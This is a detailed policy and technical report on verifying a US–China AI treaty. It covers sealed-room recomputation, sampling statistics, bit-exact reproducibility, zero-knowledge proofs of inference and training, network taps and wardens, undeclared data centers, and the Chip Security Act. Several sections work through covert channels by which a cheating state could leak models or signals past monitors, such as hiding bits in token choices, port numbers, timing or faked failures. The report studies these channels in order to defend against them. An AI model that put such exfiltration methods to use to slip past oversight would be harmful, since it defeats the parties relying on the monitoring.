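Each side has its own computer in the room, and no verdict leaves the room unless both computers produce the same one. If a record is missing or doesn't match its hash, the prover fails the audit outright. If the repeated computation gives a different result, the two sides have to investigate, because the prover may have lied, declared the wrong settings by mistake or had a technical fault.

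### How much cheating a clean audit rules out

Suppose a share p of all jobs break the rules, and a check always recognizes a violation. The chance that n random checks all come back clean is (1 − p)^n. The verifier wants to know how large p can be before a clean result becomes unlikely, say 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

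p ≈ 3/n

A verifier that finds no violations in 300 random checks can be 95 percent confident that under 1 percent of the workload breaks the rules. With 10,000 checks, the limit falls to 0.03 percent.

But a small share of a large workload can still be a lot of cheating. If a data center runs ten million jobs a day, 0.03 percent of them is 3,000 jobs. That may be tolerable if the treaty limits mass deployment of a model, but much less so if a single forbidden job could do serious harm.

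Jobs also differ in size. If one of the ten million jobs were a training run that used half the chips, 10,000 random checks would have only a 0.1 percent chance of including it. The verifier can avoid this by sampling small, roughly equal pieces of jobs, such as single passes through a model, instead of whole jobs. About half the sample would then come from the training run.

Checks can also miss violations. If a check recognizes one only with probability d, the chance that a random check exposes cheating is p × d, and the limit becomes

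p ≈ 3/(nd)

At d = 0.1, 10,000 clean checks rule out only a share above 0.3 percent, or 30,000 jobs a day. If the screening software can't recognize a kind of violation, no number of checks will detect it until someone improves the software.

False alarms weaken the result too. If honest jobs fail the check one time in a thousand, 10,000 checks a day will produce about ten failures. If the verifier cannot explain any of them, it can rule out only a share above about 0.17 percent, nearly six times the limit for a clean audit. The method therefore depends on honest computations giving the same result when repeated.

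### Why honest reruns can differ

AI chips round their results after each step, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. Suppose a chip keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A chip adds billions of numbers in parallel, in an order that can depend on its type, its software and how many other requests it is handling.

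A tiny difference can change the next token, or piece of a word, that a language model produces, and so change everything after it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one large model gave 80 different outputs to the same prompt over 1,000 runs, even though it always chose the token with the highest probability.

Karvonen and colleagues accept small differences and measure them. Language models usually choose tokens with some randomness, which comes from a starting number called a seed. If the prover discloses the seed, the verifier can repeat the same random draws, and more than 98 percent of the tokens match. Where a token differs, the method scores how far it fell short of the token the verifier's copy of the model would have chosen. Averaged over 300 tokens, the scores almost perfectly separated a model run as specified from one compressed to 4-bit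 numbers.

This is good evidence about which model ran, but a cheating prover could still hide data in its choice of tokens. If it could choose between two options for 2 percent of tokens without arousing suspicion, it could hide 20 million bits, or 2.5 megabytes, in a billion tokens of ordinary output.

Exact matches would remove that freedom. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes software that produces identical results on different graphics processors by forcing every chip to perform its operations in the same order. But it slows large matrix multiplications by up to 30 percent and adds about 60 percent overhead to running or training a one-billion-parameter model.

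They also designed a way to settle disputes that takes little computation. If two computers report different results for a training run, they compare hashes of saved stages to find the first step where they differ, and then the first operation within that step. A referee repeats only that operation. As long as one of the computers follows the protocol, the referee will accept its answer. In a sealed room, a small computer belonging to a third country could perhaps referee between two much larger ones.

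Verification may not require slowing the chips. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that ordinary software already gives bit-for-bit identical results if the verifier knows the type of chip, the exact model, the software versions, how the prover divided the model among chips and how many requests it processed together. Only the last of these changes from moment to moment, so the prover has to log one extra number for each pass through the model. The exceptions were certain programs for compressed models, because those programs add numbers in whatever order they arrive.

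Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the results of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor, including their rounding errors, and checked it on a full pass through a four-billion-parameter model. A state could use such a program to recheck work done on a rival's chips without trusting or owning those chips. His version is a slow proof of concept. Much of Nvidia's software is closed, but *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports exact matches with Nvidia's matrix multiplication library on the H100 and on the newer GB200 and GB300.

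Training is harder to repeat exactly. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang put the overhead of making it repeatable at 1.6 to 8.2 percent for a seven-billion-parameter model on eight chips, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. When developers split layers of a model between chips, as they often do with the largest models, existing settings for repeatable training reduce the bandwidth between those chips by 64 to 89 percent. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose software to avoid this loss but have not yet written it.

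### How much a verdict can leak

In the sealed room, the verifier's computer handles the prover's models and customer data, so the prover has to assume that the verifier will try to use it to send some of them out. If the computer can send only 10,000 one-bit verdicts a day, it can leak at most 10,000 bits, or 1.25 kilobytes, a day. A 405-billion-parameter model takes up about 810 gigabytes, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, and larger models take up terabytes.

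Cankaya warns that a leak of fewer than ten bits could be consequential. One bit is enough to reveal whether a new model can find a certain kind of software flaw, or whether the army is among a data center's customers. He would tolerate far larger leaks in the other direction, from the prover's servers past the verifier's monitors, because hidden AI work needs much more communication to be useful.

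The verifier's computer can also signal by giving a wrong answer on purpose. The prover's computer then disagrees, so no verdict leaves the room, but the verifier notices that the verdict is missing. Cankaya's limit on deliberate faults counts each fault as one bit.

This count is too low if the verifier knows which job each missing verdict belongs to. A single fault among 10,000 verdicts can occur in any of 10,000 positions, so its position alone carries about 13 bits. At 10,000 verdicts a day, a limit of one fault per thousand would allow ten faults a day, which could carry about 111 bits, enough to leak a 256-bit encryption key in three days.

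The room could instead release a single verdict on each day's 10,000 checks, which would cut the leak to about one bit a day. After a failure, the verifier would need to know which job caused it, and each further answer would disclose a little more. A daily verdict is practical only if honest reruns almost never fail, because at ten false alarms a day every batch would fail. The timing of a verdict can also reveal information, so Cankaya would let the prover's equipment delay the verdicts and send them in batches or at random times.

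### Proofs that replace the sealed room

With a zero-knowledge proof, the prover would run the computation on its own machines and produce a short mathematical proof of the result, which the verifier would check on its own computer. The verifier's computer would never need access to the prover's data, so it could not leak that data even if it were rigged.

The prover first writes the computation as a huge set of equations and commits to the model's weights and every intermediate value. Many of the equations set a long sum of products equal to a certain number, because matrix multiplication consists of such sums. The sumcheck protocol lets the verifier check a sum without adding up all its terms. Suppose the prover claims that f(x, y) = 3xy + 2x + y adds up to 9 over the four cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1.

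1. The prover adds the cases y = 0 and y = 1 and sends the result, g(x) = 7x + 1. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 1 + 8 = 9.
2. The verifier picks a random x, such as 5, and works out that g(5) = 36.
3. The prover sends f with x set to 5, which is h(y) = 16y + 10. The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = 10 + 26 = 36.
4. The verifier picks a random y, such as 4, and checks that h(4) and f(5, 4) are both 74.

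A prover that claimed a total of 10 would have to send a false g in the first step. Two different straight lines meet at one point at most, so unless the verifier happened to pick that point, the prover would need another false line in the third step, and the last check would almost certainly fail. Real systems pick from so many numbers that a false claim has almost no chance of passing. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes only 30 rounds. In the zero-knowledge version, the verifier never sees f. The prover masks its messages and uses its earlier commitments to prove the final value.

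A proof can cover a single answer, a step of training or a test of a finished model. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) covers a test of a finished model. The developer commits to the model before the auditor picks the test questions, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. The developer then proves how well the model scored. The proof takes no longer for a model that trained for months than for one that trained for a day. But it doesn't show how the developer trained the model, or that no other model exists.

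### What the proofs cost

Xia and colleagues collected the costs that developers report for such systems, including these:

| System | What it proves | Model size (parameters) | Time to make the proof | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 803 seconds | One Nvidia A100 |
| DeepProve | A whole generated text | 270 million | 0.7 to 0.9 seconds per token | Server without AI chips |
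| VeriLoRA | One step of fine-tuning | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds | One Nvidia A100 |
| zkLLMPoT | One test on 512 tokens (main operations only) | 13 billion | 131 seconds | One Nvidia A100 |

The fine-tuning proof takes about a thousand times as long as the step it proves. The company Attestable claims in a blog post that it can prove the output of a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens a second on a single H100. That would be a large improvement, but the claim has not been peer reviewed.

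All the figures here are rough. Xia and colleagues ran zkLLM on a seven-billion-parameter model and got a proof in 48 seconds, while *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives 388 seconds for a model of the same size. The 2026 paper proposes a much faster method, in which the prover commits to the whole computation in about six milliseconds and reveals a small random part of it. But each proof contains some of the model's weights and internal values, so a state guarding its best model is unlikely to accept this method.

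Slow proofs may still be practical, because the 3/n rule requires only a fixed number of them. Cankaya imagines 200,000 chips that handle 17 billion requests a day with a 13-billion-parameter model. At 803 seconds per proof, 100 more chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If every proof were valid, the verifier could rule out violations in more than 0.03 percent of requests.

For a model 100 times larger, he assumes that each proof would take ten times as much computation, because the computation for zkLLM's proofs grew roughly with the square root of model size. Liang and colleagues report timings that roughly fit this pattern between 1 and 13 billion parameters, but the pattern may not hold for models with over a trillion. If computation grew in proportion to model size, the same number of proofs would take 10,000 chips, or 5 percent of the fleet, instead of 1,000.

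### Proving a training run

Proving every step of a large training run is out of reach. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that it would multiply the cost of training about 500,000 times. They propose sampling instead. During training, the developer publishes hashes of selected internal values at every step, and monitors on the network cables make it hard to invent steps that never happened. The auditor later picks a step and some of the numbers in it. The developer repeats the step and proves that those numbers are correct. If 1 percent of the numbers were wrong, the chance of missing the error with 4,605 random picks would be

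0.99^4605 ≈ 10^−20

Each proof could also add the step's operations to a running total and fail if the total exceeded a treaty limit. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the scheme would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training, mostly because training would have to be made repeatable, and that a working demonstration would take about 36 months. They list 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is proving backpropagation, the calculation of how to adjust the weights, for a model with at least a million parameters. VeriLoRA has proved fine-tuning steps on much larger models, but it trains only a small add-on and proves a simplified version of the arithmetic.

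That simplification is common because proof systems work with whole numbers, while AI chips round fractions. A proof of slightly different arithmetic can't confirm a hash of the chip's actual output. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would solve this by building the standard rounding rules into the proof. However, Cankaya reproduced Nvidia's results by modeling chips that don't follow the standard rules, but add several products at once and cut off the extra digits. The proof system would probably need separate rules for each type of chip, which engineers could work out by testing the chips, as they did for Cankaya's program.

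The scheme also covers only one kind of training so far. It leaves out models that activate only some parameters for each token, reinforcement learning after the main training run, and training spread over several data centers. Developers increasingly rely on the first two, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge, so a treaty relying on such proofs today would not cover much of the training it was meant to limit.

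## Verification without a chip that both sides trust

Until zero-knowledge proofs can replace the sealed room, some computer has to read the prover's data. In Cankaya's system, each side relies only on computers it made itself, and the only parts both sides have to trust are simple optical ones, such as fiber splitters.

### One request through the system

Suppose a customer in Shanghai asks an AI model in a Chinese data center to summarize a contract. The model runs on a few hundred AI chips, which exchange data freely with each other but can exchange data with anything outside the group only through monitored cables.

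1. The request arrives through one of these cables, and the summary leaves through it. A splitter gives an American-made tap an exact copy of the traffic.
2. The tap hashes the traffic in groups of packets, the small units in which networks send data. It has only fixed circuits and can't tell a contract from a software update.
3. The hashes travel to Washington over a separate fiber, and another splitter gives Beijing a copy. Both governments store them.
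4. Beijing recomputes the hashes to check them, keeps the traffic and writes a manifest, an index of which hashes belong to which files.
5. Months later, Washington happens to pick the hashes that cover the summary. Its choice enters the sealed room through a data diode, an optical link that lets light travel in only one direction.
6. Each side's computers in the room check the records and repeat the job, and a verdict goes to both governments only if the computers agree.

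Each government records when a hash arrives. The tap doesn't record times, because the last digits of a precise timestamp could carry a hidden message. Beijing can also give Washington a simplified manifest that labels some hashes as answers to customers and others as file downloads. This helps Washington decide what to check, and the computers in the room can expose a false label.

Cankaya recommends putting at least three sets of computers in the room, including one that a third party would trust. The sets would come from different suppliers and run different software, so that a single flaw would be unlikely to affect them all. The extra set makes a false verdict harder to arrange, but it also gives another party's machine access to the prover's secrets.

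Repeating the computation takes fast AI chips, and a government may have to use its rival's. Beijing, for example, might need Nvidia chips to check an American data center. A small, simple computer that Beijing trusted would control the chips. It would give them the model and the input but not the output that the Americans had claimed, then compare the chips' output with the claimed one. A rigged chip couldn't just repeat the claimed output, because it wouldn't have it. However, the Americans may have written the input, and could hide the claimed output there in a code that only the rigged chip can read. Beijing could guard against this by repeating some checks on its own ordinary processors, using Cankaya's slower program for reproducing Nvidia's results.

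### Fresh light and shared random numbers

Beijing's copy of the hashes shows which bits the tap sent, but a rigged tap could also hide a message in the light itself, for instance in tiny changes of timing or wavelength. Beijing therefore puts its own equipment on the fiber, which converts the light into electrical signals, reads the bits and resends only those bits with a new laser at times Beijing chooses.

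Beijing's equipment could then alter the hashes before they reach Washington. To detect this, another splitter sends some of the new light back to the American tap, which compares it with the signal the tap originally sent. If the two differ, the tap has to alert Washington, but its only line runs through Beijing's equipment. Cankaya lists a secure alarm channel among the open problems. As a partial solution, the tap could sign its hashes, so that Beijing can't forge replacements, and stop sending them if it finds a mismatch.

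Signatures could themselves leak secrets. Without the key, Beijing can't recompute a signature to check it, as it can with a hash. Many signature methods allow several valid signatures on the same data, and a rigged tap could encode stolen data in its choice among them. The two sides would need a method that allows only one valid signature for any given data.

In Cankaya's sequence, the hashes leave before Beijing recomputes them. A rigged tap could therefore replace a 256-bit hash with a 256-bit encryption key, and Beijing would discover the theft too late. The risk of exposure might deter Washington from trying this. But Beijing's equipment can already delay the hashes, so it could hold each batch until it has checked them.

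Beijing might hide messages in the traffic that leaves the data center, perhaps to smuggle out a forbidden model it had secretly trained there. Packets carry addressing information that the sender can partly choose. For example, a data center that opens a connection picks one of about 28,000 port numbers, and this choice can convey almost 15 bits. At 1,000 connections a second, that comes to about 160 megabytes a day. A device called an active warden removes such messages by rewriting the parts of each packet that the sender could choose. It keeps a table of the original numbers so that replies still reach the right program.

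The warden can set unused parts of a packet to zero, but some numbers have to be unpredictable, because an attacker who guessed them could hijack the connection. If Beijing chose these numbers, it could hide messages in them. If Washington chose them, it could use them to attack Beijing's connections. Cankaya and colleagues propose that the two sides generate them with a joint coin flip:

1. Each side's device picks a random number and sends the other device its hash.
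2. After both hashes have arrived, the devices reveal their numbers and check them against the hashes.
3. They combine the numbers bit by bit, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. For example, 1011 and 0110 give 1101.

The result is random as long as either side chose its number at random, because neither could change its number after seeing the other's. In practice, the numbers are long enough that nobody can guess them from their hashes. The side that reveals second could still refuse to reveal its number if it disliked the result, but the other side would notice. The devices prepare the numbers in bulk and the warden uses them in a fixed order, so both sides can check the rewritten packets through splitters. The American device has the numbers before the warden uses them, so Beijing must make sure the device can't send them to the United States.

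### The Secure Gateway Device

In April 2026, Cankaya and colleagues combined the warden and the tap in a design they call the Secure Gateway Device. They require it to capture all traffic between a data center and the outside world and to keep either side from hiding much information in that traffic. It also has to fit existing data centers with 100,000 chips or more and handle millions of packets a second with little delay. It would sit just inside the point where the data center removes the encryption that protects traffic on the internet.

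They estimate the load for 100,000 Nvidia Hopper chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second. In the least efficient case, every token travels in its own packet with about 200 bytes of formatting:

100,000 × 2,000 × 200 bytes = 40 gigabytes a second

Twelve copies of a hashing circuit could keep up with this traffic, and would take up about 13 percent of a reprogrammable chip that costs around $4,000. The prover also has to store the traffic for as long as the agreement requires. A year's traffic, about 1,260 petabytes, would fill 45,000 hard drives. At €500 each, the drives would cost €22.5 million, which Cankaya and colleagues estimate is less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data center. The hashes would take up another 200 petabytes if each packet had its own, or 2 petabytes if each hash covered 100 packets.

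Hashing more packets together also protects the prover's secrets. If a hash covered only one token in a standard format, the token would be easy to guess, because a model's vocabulary has only about 200,000 tokens. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a single chip as fast as those used to mine Bitcoin could try every plausible sequence of almost seven tokens in a month. When a hash covers 100 packets, the text is far too long to recover this way.

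They expect the parts for a demonstration device to cost less than the engineers' time. Stock exchanges and military networks already use similar taps, and researchers at Rice University have turned a commercial network switch into a warden that can handle 100 gigabits a second. But nobody has built a system that combines the two. The team's simulation, written in Python, processed about 39 megabits a second, roughly 1/8,000 of the estimated load. Cankaya says nobody has built a warden from fixed circuits, which would be harder to attack than a reprogrammed switch.

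The estimates assume that the data center mainly answers requests from outside customers, and that guards prevent anyone from bypassing the device. Cankaya and colleagues leave it to a separate facility to repeat and screen computations, and to others to detect secret data centers. They also leave it to the treaty to limit unverifiable data in the traffic, such as chip temperature readings.

### What could still leave the data center

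To prevent signaling through timing, the gateway collects packets for about 10 milliseconds and releases them on a fixed schedule. On a 100-gigabit cable, up to 625,000 small packets can arrive in that time. A sender could still signal about 19 bits through the number of packets and far more through their order. Cankaya and colleagues would therefore fix how many packets each connection sends and the order in which the connections take turns.

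The model's answers are a much bigger problem. If the sealed room tolerates small differences when it repeats a computation, a cheating prover can hide about 0.1 bits in each token. With 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, this adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The gateway paper calls this the main remaining challenge, so the system depends heavily on making computations exactly reproducible.

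The prover could also leak data by faking hardware failures. Cankaya and colleagues expect about 96 genuine failures a day among 200,000 chips. If Beijing chose when each failure cut off an answer, it could send about 13 bits per failure, or roughly 1 kilobit a day. This estimate is probably too low, because Beijing could also choose which answer to cut off. Choosing among a million answers would add about 20 bits per failure, for a total of some 3 kilobits a day. Sending a one-terabyte model at that rate would still take almost seven million years.

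Some kinds of cheating could require getting only a short message out. Cankaya concedes in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* that the device keeps the results of hidden work from leaving but doesn't prevent the work itself. Beijing could disguise instructions as customers' requests, since nobody can say what an honest request should look like. The chips could then work for weeks on a question with a one-bit answer, such as whether a particular attack would succeed.

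To make hidden work harder, the verifier could check what the chips' memory contains. It would fill the memory with random data, then demand randomly chosen pieces back within a strict time limit. A server's own memory responds in about 0.1 microseconds, while fetching data from another server takes one to two microseconds, so the prover couldn't easily store the data elsewhere. Filling the working memory of a group of chips would take tens of minutes, and filling its drives would take hours. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a device on the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's. He also suggests comparing the work the prover declares with the work its chips could have done, which would expose large amounts of idle time.

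### Earlier designs and the six layers

In 2025, Harack and colleagues proposed "digital perimeters", which record everything that crosses a data center's boundary and commit the prover to a cluster's traffic. The gateway design builds on this work by adding a way for rivals to make such a perimeter without sharing a processor.

Also in 2025, Baker and colleagues described six layers of verification. The first uses security features inside the AI chips, such as secure boot and confidential computing. The second uses network taps, and the third uses sensors that measure properties such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

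Cankaya's system relies mainly on network taps. Its sensors detect secret transmissions instead of measuring what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues want the layers of verification to be largely independent, so that a cheat who defeats one still has to defeat the others. If three independent layers each had a 40 percent chance of missing a hidden project, all three would miss it only 6.4 percent of the time. The layers that rely on people are less independent than this calculation requires. If only a dozen loyal engineers know about a project, whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence could all fail for the same reason. Taps complement these layers well because they don't depend on anyone talking.

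### Data centers that nobody declared

Taps can't detect anything in a building where nobody has installed them, and Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think verification is most likely to fail there. They divide verification into three tasks, which are preventing violations at monitored facilities (with taps, other off-chip devices and repeated computations), making sure that new chips go to such facilities, and finding existing chips elsewhere. They expect the first two tasks to remain feasible even if dangerous AI comes to need far fewer chips, but think finding hidden chips would become intractable.

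The research organization Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. Satellites can reliably spot a facility by its cooling equipment if it uses more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A facility with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter container. If a state actively concealed its chips, even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 of them might escape detection.

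How much a secret site matters depends on the treaty's limits. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set strict limits on training, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and might average 40 percent of that during training. A secret site with 10,000 of them would then take three days to reach the lowest limit, a month to reach 10^25 operations and eight years to reach the highest limit.

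Every design that monitors known data centers has this problem, and better taps wouldn't solve it. Tracking new chips from the factory would help, because a hidden stock could no longer grow and would gradually become obsolete. Until then, the treaty would depend on intelligence agencies, whose abilities are hard to judge from public information.

### Guarding the building

Avoiding a shared chip also means relying more on guards. Cankaya wants continuous monitoring of the building's perimeter, the cables, everyone who enters and every device they touch. The verifier would install sensors to detect suspicious radio signals and sounds from the servers, and these sensors could send the verifier only an alarm. Inspectors would take random samples of the splitters and other optical parts to a laboratory.

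Guards don't have to block every signal from the servers. Cankaya thinks jammers, enclosures and power-line filters could keep secret transmissions below a few kilobits a second. At 1 kilobit a second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to transmit. But workers still assemble and test the best power-line filters largely by hand, and nobody makes such protections in the quantities a large data center would need.

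The sealed room needs much stricter protection, because a few leaked bits could harm the prover. It might contain only three racks of equipment, which makes this more practical. But the prover must either guard a separate room at every data center or send secrets from several data centers to a shared one.

The guards and inspectors could also be spies. Cankaya suggests that the prover could insist on inspection teams whose members have diverse backgrounds and watch one another. A government that refuses foreign chips in its data centers may find permanent foreign guards no easier to accept. But it can search guards at the door and replace any it suspects, while it can't remove a flaw from a chip.

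### Training runs and honest mistakes

During training, most data moves between chips inside the building. A tap on the outside cables would record little besides the training data going in and the model coming out. According to Cankaya, the parties could monitor training either by treating the entire cluster as one monitored group or by tapping the links between chips. Those links carry so much data that the taps could probably record only random samples.

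A training step is also harder to repeat than an answer, even if the arithmetic is reproducible, because the computers in the sealed room need the model as it was before the step, and developers save it only occasionally. If each step takes five seconds, the developer saves the model every 100 steps, and the room has 1 percent as many chips as the cluster, repeating the steps between two saved versions would take about 14 hours. The computers could therefore check about 100 of these intervals in a 60-day training run. If they found no mismatches, the records for up to 3 percent of the run could still be false, by the 3/n rule. If the developer saved the model ten times as often, the computers could check about 1,000 shorter intervals and reduce this to 0.3 percent, but the prover would have to store ten times as many copies of the model.

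Honest failures can also cause mismatches. If Washington treated every mismatch as fraud, the agreement would soon collapse, but if it accepted every excuse, Beijing could cheat freely. Cankaya cites the overconfident judgment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical evidence. He wants the parties to find out in advance which innocent faults occur and how often. They would also agree on a series of increasingly intrusive steps that ends with a finding of either error or malice. He leaves the details of these steps open.

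Repeating the check would resolve some mismatches. If a stray particle flipped a bit in the sealed room, the second attempt should match the record. A fault in the original computation would still cause a mismatch, but genuine faults should be rare and scattered. To disguise cheating as faults, a prover would have to cheat about as rarely as faults occur, and in equally random places. This would rule out a large hidden training run, although the prover might still be able to send an occasional secret message.

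### Taps compared with flexHEG

FlexHEG, the open guarantee processor that shares a secure enclosure with an AI chip, tries to solve the same problem with one device that all sides can trust. The table compares the two designs.

| | Taps and sealed rooms | FlexHEG |
|---|---|---|
| Time to deploy | Weeks or months (a goal) | 2 to 4 years if easy to add to existing hardware, otherwise 3.7 to 7.9 |
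| Use with existing chips | Yes | Only in some versions, such as one in the network controller |
| Enforcement | Left to governments | Can block forbidden work |
| Shared parts that both sides must trust | Splitters, data diodes and physical security | Guarantee processor and enclosure |
| Undeclared data centers | Not covered | Covered if chips can't run without the guarantee processor |

The difference in time is smaller than the table suggests. Cankaya's target of weeks or months is for installing devices whose supply chains already exist, but engineers first have to build the warden, the alarm channel and the sealed room and try to break them. Taps should still be ready sooner, because they don't require chipmakers to change their products.

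Both designs may need guards. Petrie and Aarne thought state attackers could probably defeat the best existing enclosures, so an early flexHEG would need physical monitoring too. Once enclosures improved, flexHEG could work with fewer inspectors, which would be an advantage for a treaty covering thousands of sites.

Taps and flexHEGs differ most in what happens when an agreement breaks down. A government that left the treaty could unplug the taps and keep using its chips, while flexHEGs could continue to restrict them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect cutting the power to a monitored facility to be a reliable last resort. But they don't consider how the United States and China would verify each other's enforcement, and the government that broke the treaty would usually control the power supply.

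The lack of enforcement may be an advantage for two rivals, because Washington couldn't use the tap to stop Beijing's chips. But the warden could interrupt all the chips' traffic, so the prover would want to own it and keep spares. Rivals could install taps first and add flexHEGs later if they came to trust a shared processor.

### Pilots at Amodo and Lucid Computing

On July 28, 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing the automation of AI development. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two pilots that could contribute to such tools. In one, Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is combining network taps with repeated computation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It compares outputs using DiFR, a method from Karvonen and colleagues that accepts small differences. The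 pilot could show whether taps and repeated computation work together on real hardware, but accepting small differences would leave some room for messages hidden in a model's answers.

In *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the startup Lucid Computing describes a testbed it has set up inside a research cluster. The first version adds monitoring to two servers with eight H100 chips each and tests three claims, one of them about where the computing takes place. An independent team tries to defeat the system, and Lucid can't review the team's plan of attack in advance. The parties agree before testing begins to publish the results, including failures.

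Amodo's pilot is closer to Cankaya's design, since Lucid's testbed relies on security features rooted in the hardware. Neither company's announcement reports results or describes a test in which two opposing teams each build their own devices and try to cheat each other through the splitters between them. Such a test would need only a few servers, and Cankaya and colleagues consider a demonstration with one AI server, a gateway and a verification server representative of much larger systems.

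## The export-control origin of chip mechanisms and China's response

American policymakers first took up the idea of chip-monitoring devices as a way to keep advanced chips out of China, without China's agreement. Under a treaty, the devices would be used to monitor governments that had consented to it.

### Proposals to enforce export controls through chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Secure, Governable Chips*, which proposed security features on the chips themselves to help enforce such rules. *Secure, Governable Chips* called export controls a "lackluster" solution on their own. It argued that they had to be far-reaching to work, which hurt American companies and risked a "de-Americanization" of the chip supply chain, and that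 on-chip security features could allow narrower rules.

One of these features was an expiring license. A government or an international regulator could cut off a user's access to AI training by refusing to renew the license, as Knight explained in *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay* (2024). Beijing would fear the same kind of off-switch in a treaty.

RAND published a similar proposal, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, the same month. According to its subtitle, the aim was to exempt chips from export controls that would otherwise apply to them. The blogger struct (2024) compared both proposals to digital rights management, the technology that stops people from copying films and games they have bought. The comparison is apt because in both cases the maker designs the product to limit what its owner can do with it.

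Some of the same researchers later worked on verification between states. Onni Aarne, who wrote the CNAS (2024) report with Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, later developed the flexHEG proposal with Petrie. Gabriel Kulp, the lead author at RAND, later helped Baker and colleagues write their study of international agreements. The overlap is unsurprising in such a small field, but a Chinese official checking the background of a supposedly neutral design would soon find it.

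In December 2024, CNAS returned to the subject with *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, a paper about smuggling that proposed hardware-enabled mechanisms to make export controls easier to target. CNAS explained in the summary that existing controls were hard to enforce and that buyers could evade them through shell companies (CNAS 2024).

### What the Chip Security Act would require

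Members of Congress turned the idea into a bill, the Chip Security Act, in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). In June, Huizenga proposed adding a version of it to the annual defense bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

Huizenga's text would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-center chips sent abroad. The mechanism has to show reliably whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern", a category that includes countries under an American arms embargo, such as China. It does not have to be inside the chip. Commerce could accept any of the following:

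- regular inspections or inventories at the buyer's site
- regular statements from an American company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that it can account for all its chips
- a location check in which the chip answers signals from a trusted server
- another method that shows with "significant confidence" that the chip has not been diverted

Commerce could also keep a register of every exported chip's location and current user. If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, Commerce would have to recommend mechanisms to Congress in July 2027, propose a rule in September and finish it by the end of the year. By the end of 2028, it would have to study whether chips needed stronger mechanisms, including ways to prevent "unauthorized use", and it could later require them.

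The Chip Security Act would cost little to administer. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates the cost at $12 million through 2031, enough for ten extra staff. The office also expects the act to lead Commerce to refuse more export licenses.

None of the requirements would apply to chips inside the United States. A device for verifying a treaty would have to report on American data centers as well as Chinese ones, so the system Congress envisions could supply some useful technology but would not cover the American side.

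### What the bill says about shut-off functions

Supporters argue that the bill rules out the feature China fears most. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. Huizenga's text is weaker, providing only that nothing in it may be read as directing Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) The bill therefore doesn't order Commerce to require a kill switch, but it doesn't prohibit anyone from building one. Another clause preserves Commerce's existing powers under export-control law.

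The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* criticized an earlier, broader version of the bill that would have required the Commerce Department to assess mechanisms for checking a chip's workload, slowing the chip down or shutting it off. That version required only a study, and the sponsors later added the reassuring language. But Beijing can still cite the bill's history as evidence of American interest in remote shutdown.

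### The bill's status in December 2026

*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, July 2026) reported that the Senate's defense bill would probably include the Chip Security Act and two related measures. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would block for at least 18 months sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell. The other, the Match Act, would further restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

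The three bills gained momentum in November, after reports that Chinese intelligence might have targeted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Republic World's *US Senators Push Tougher China AI Chip Curbs Amid National Security Concerns* notes that no investigation has established that he knowingly helped Chinese intelligence or that anyone obtained company secrets. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless.

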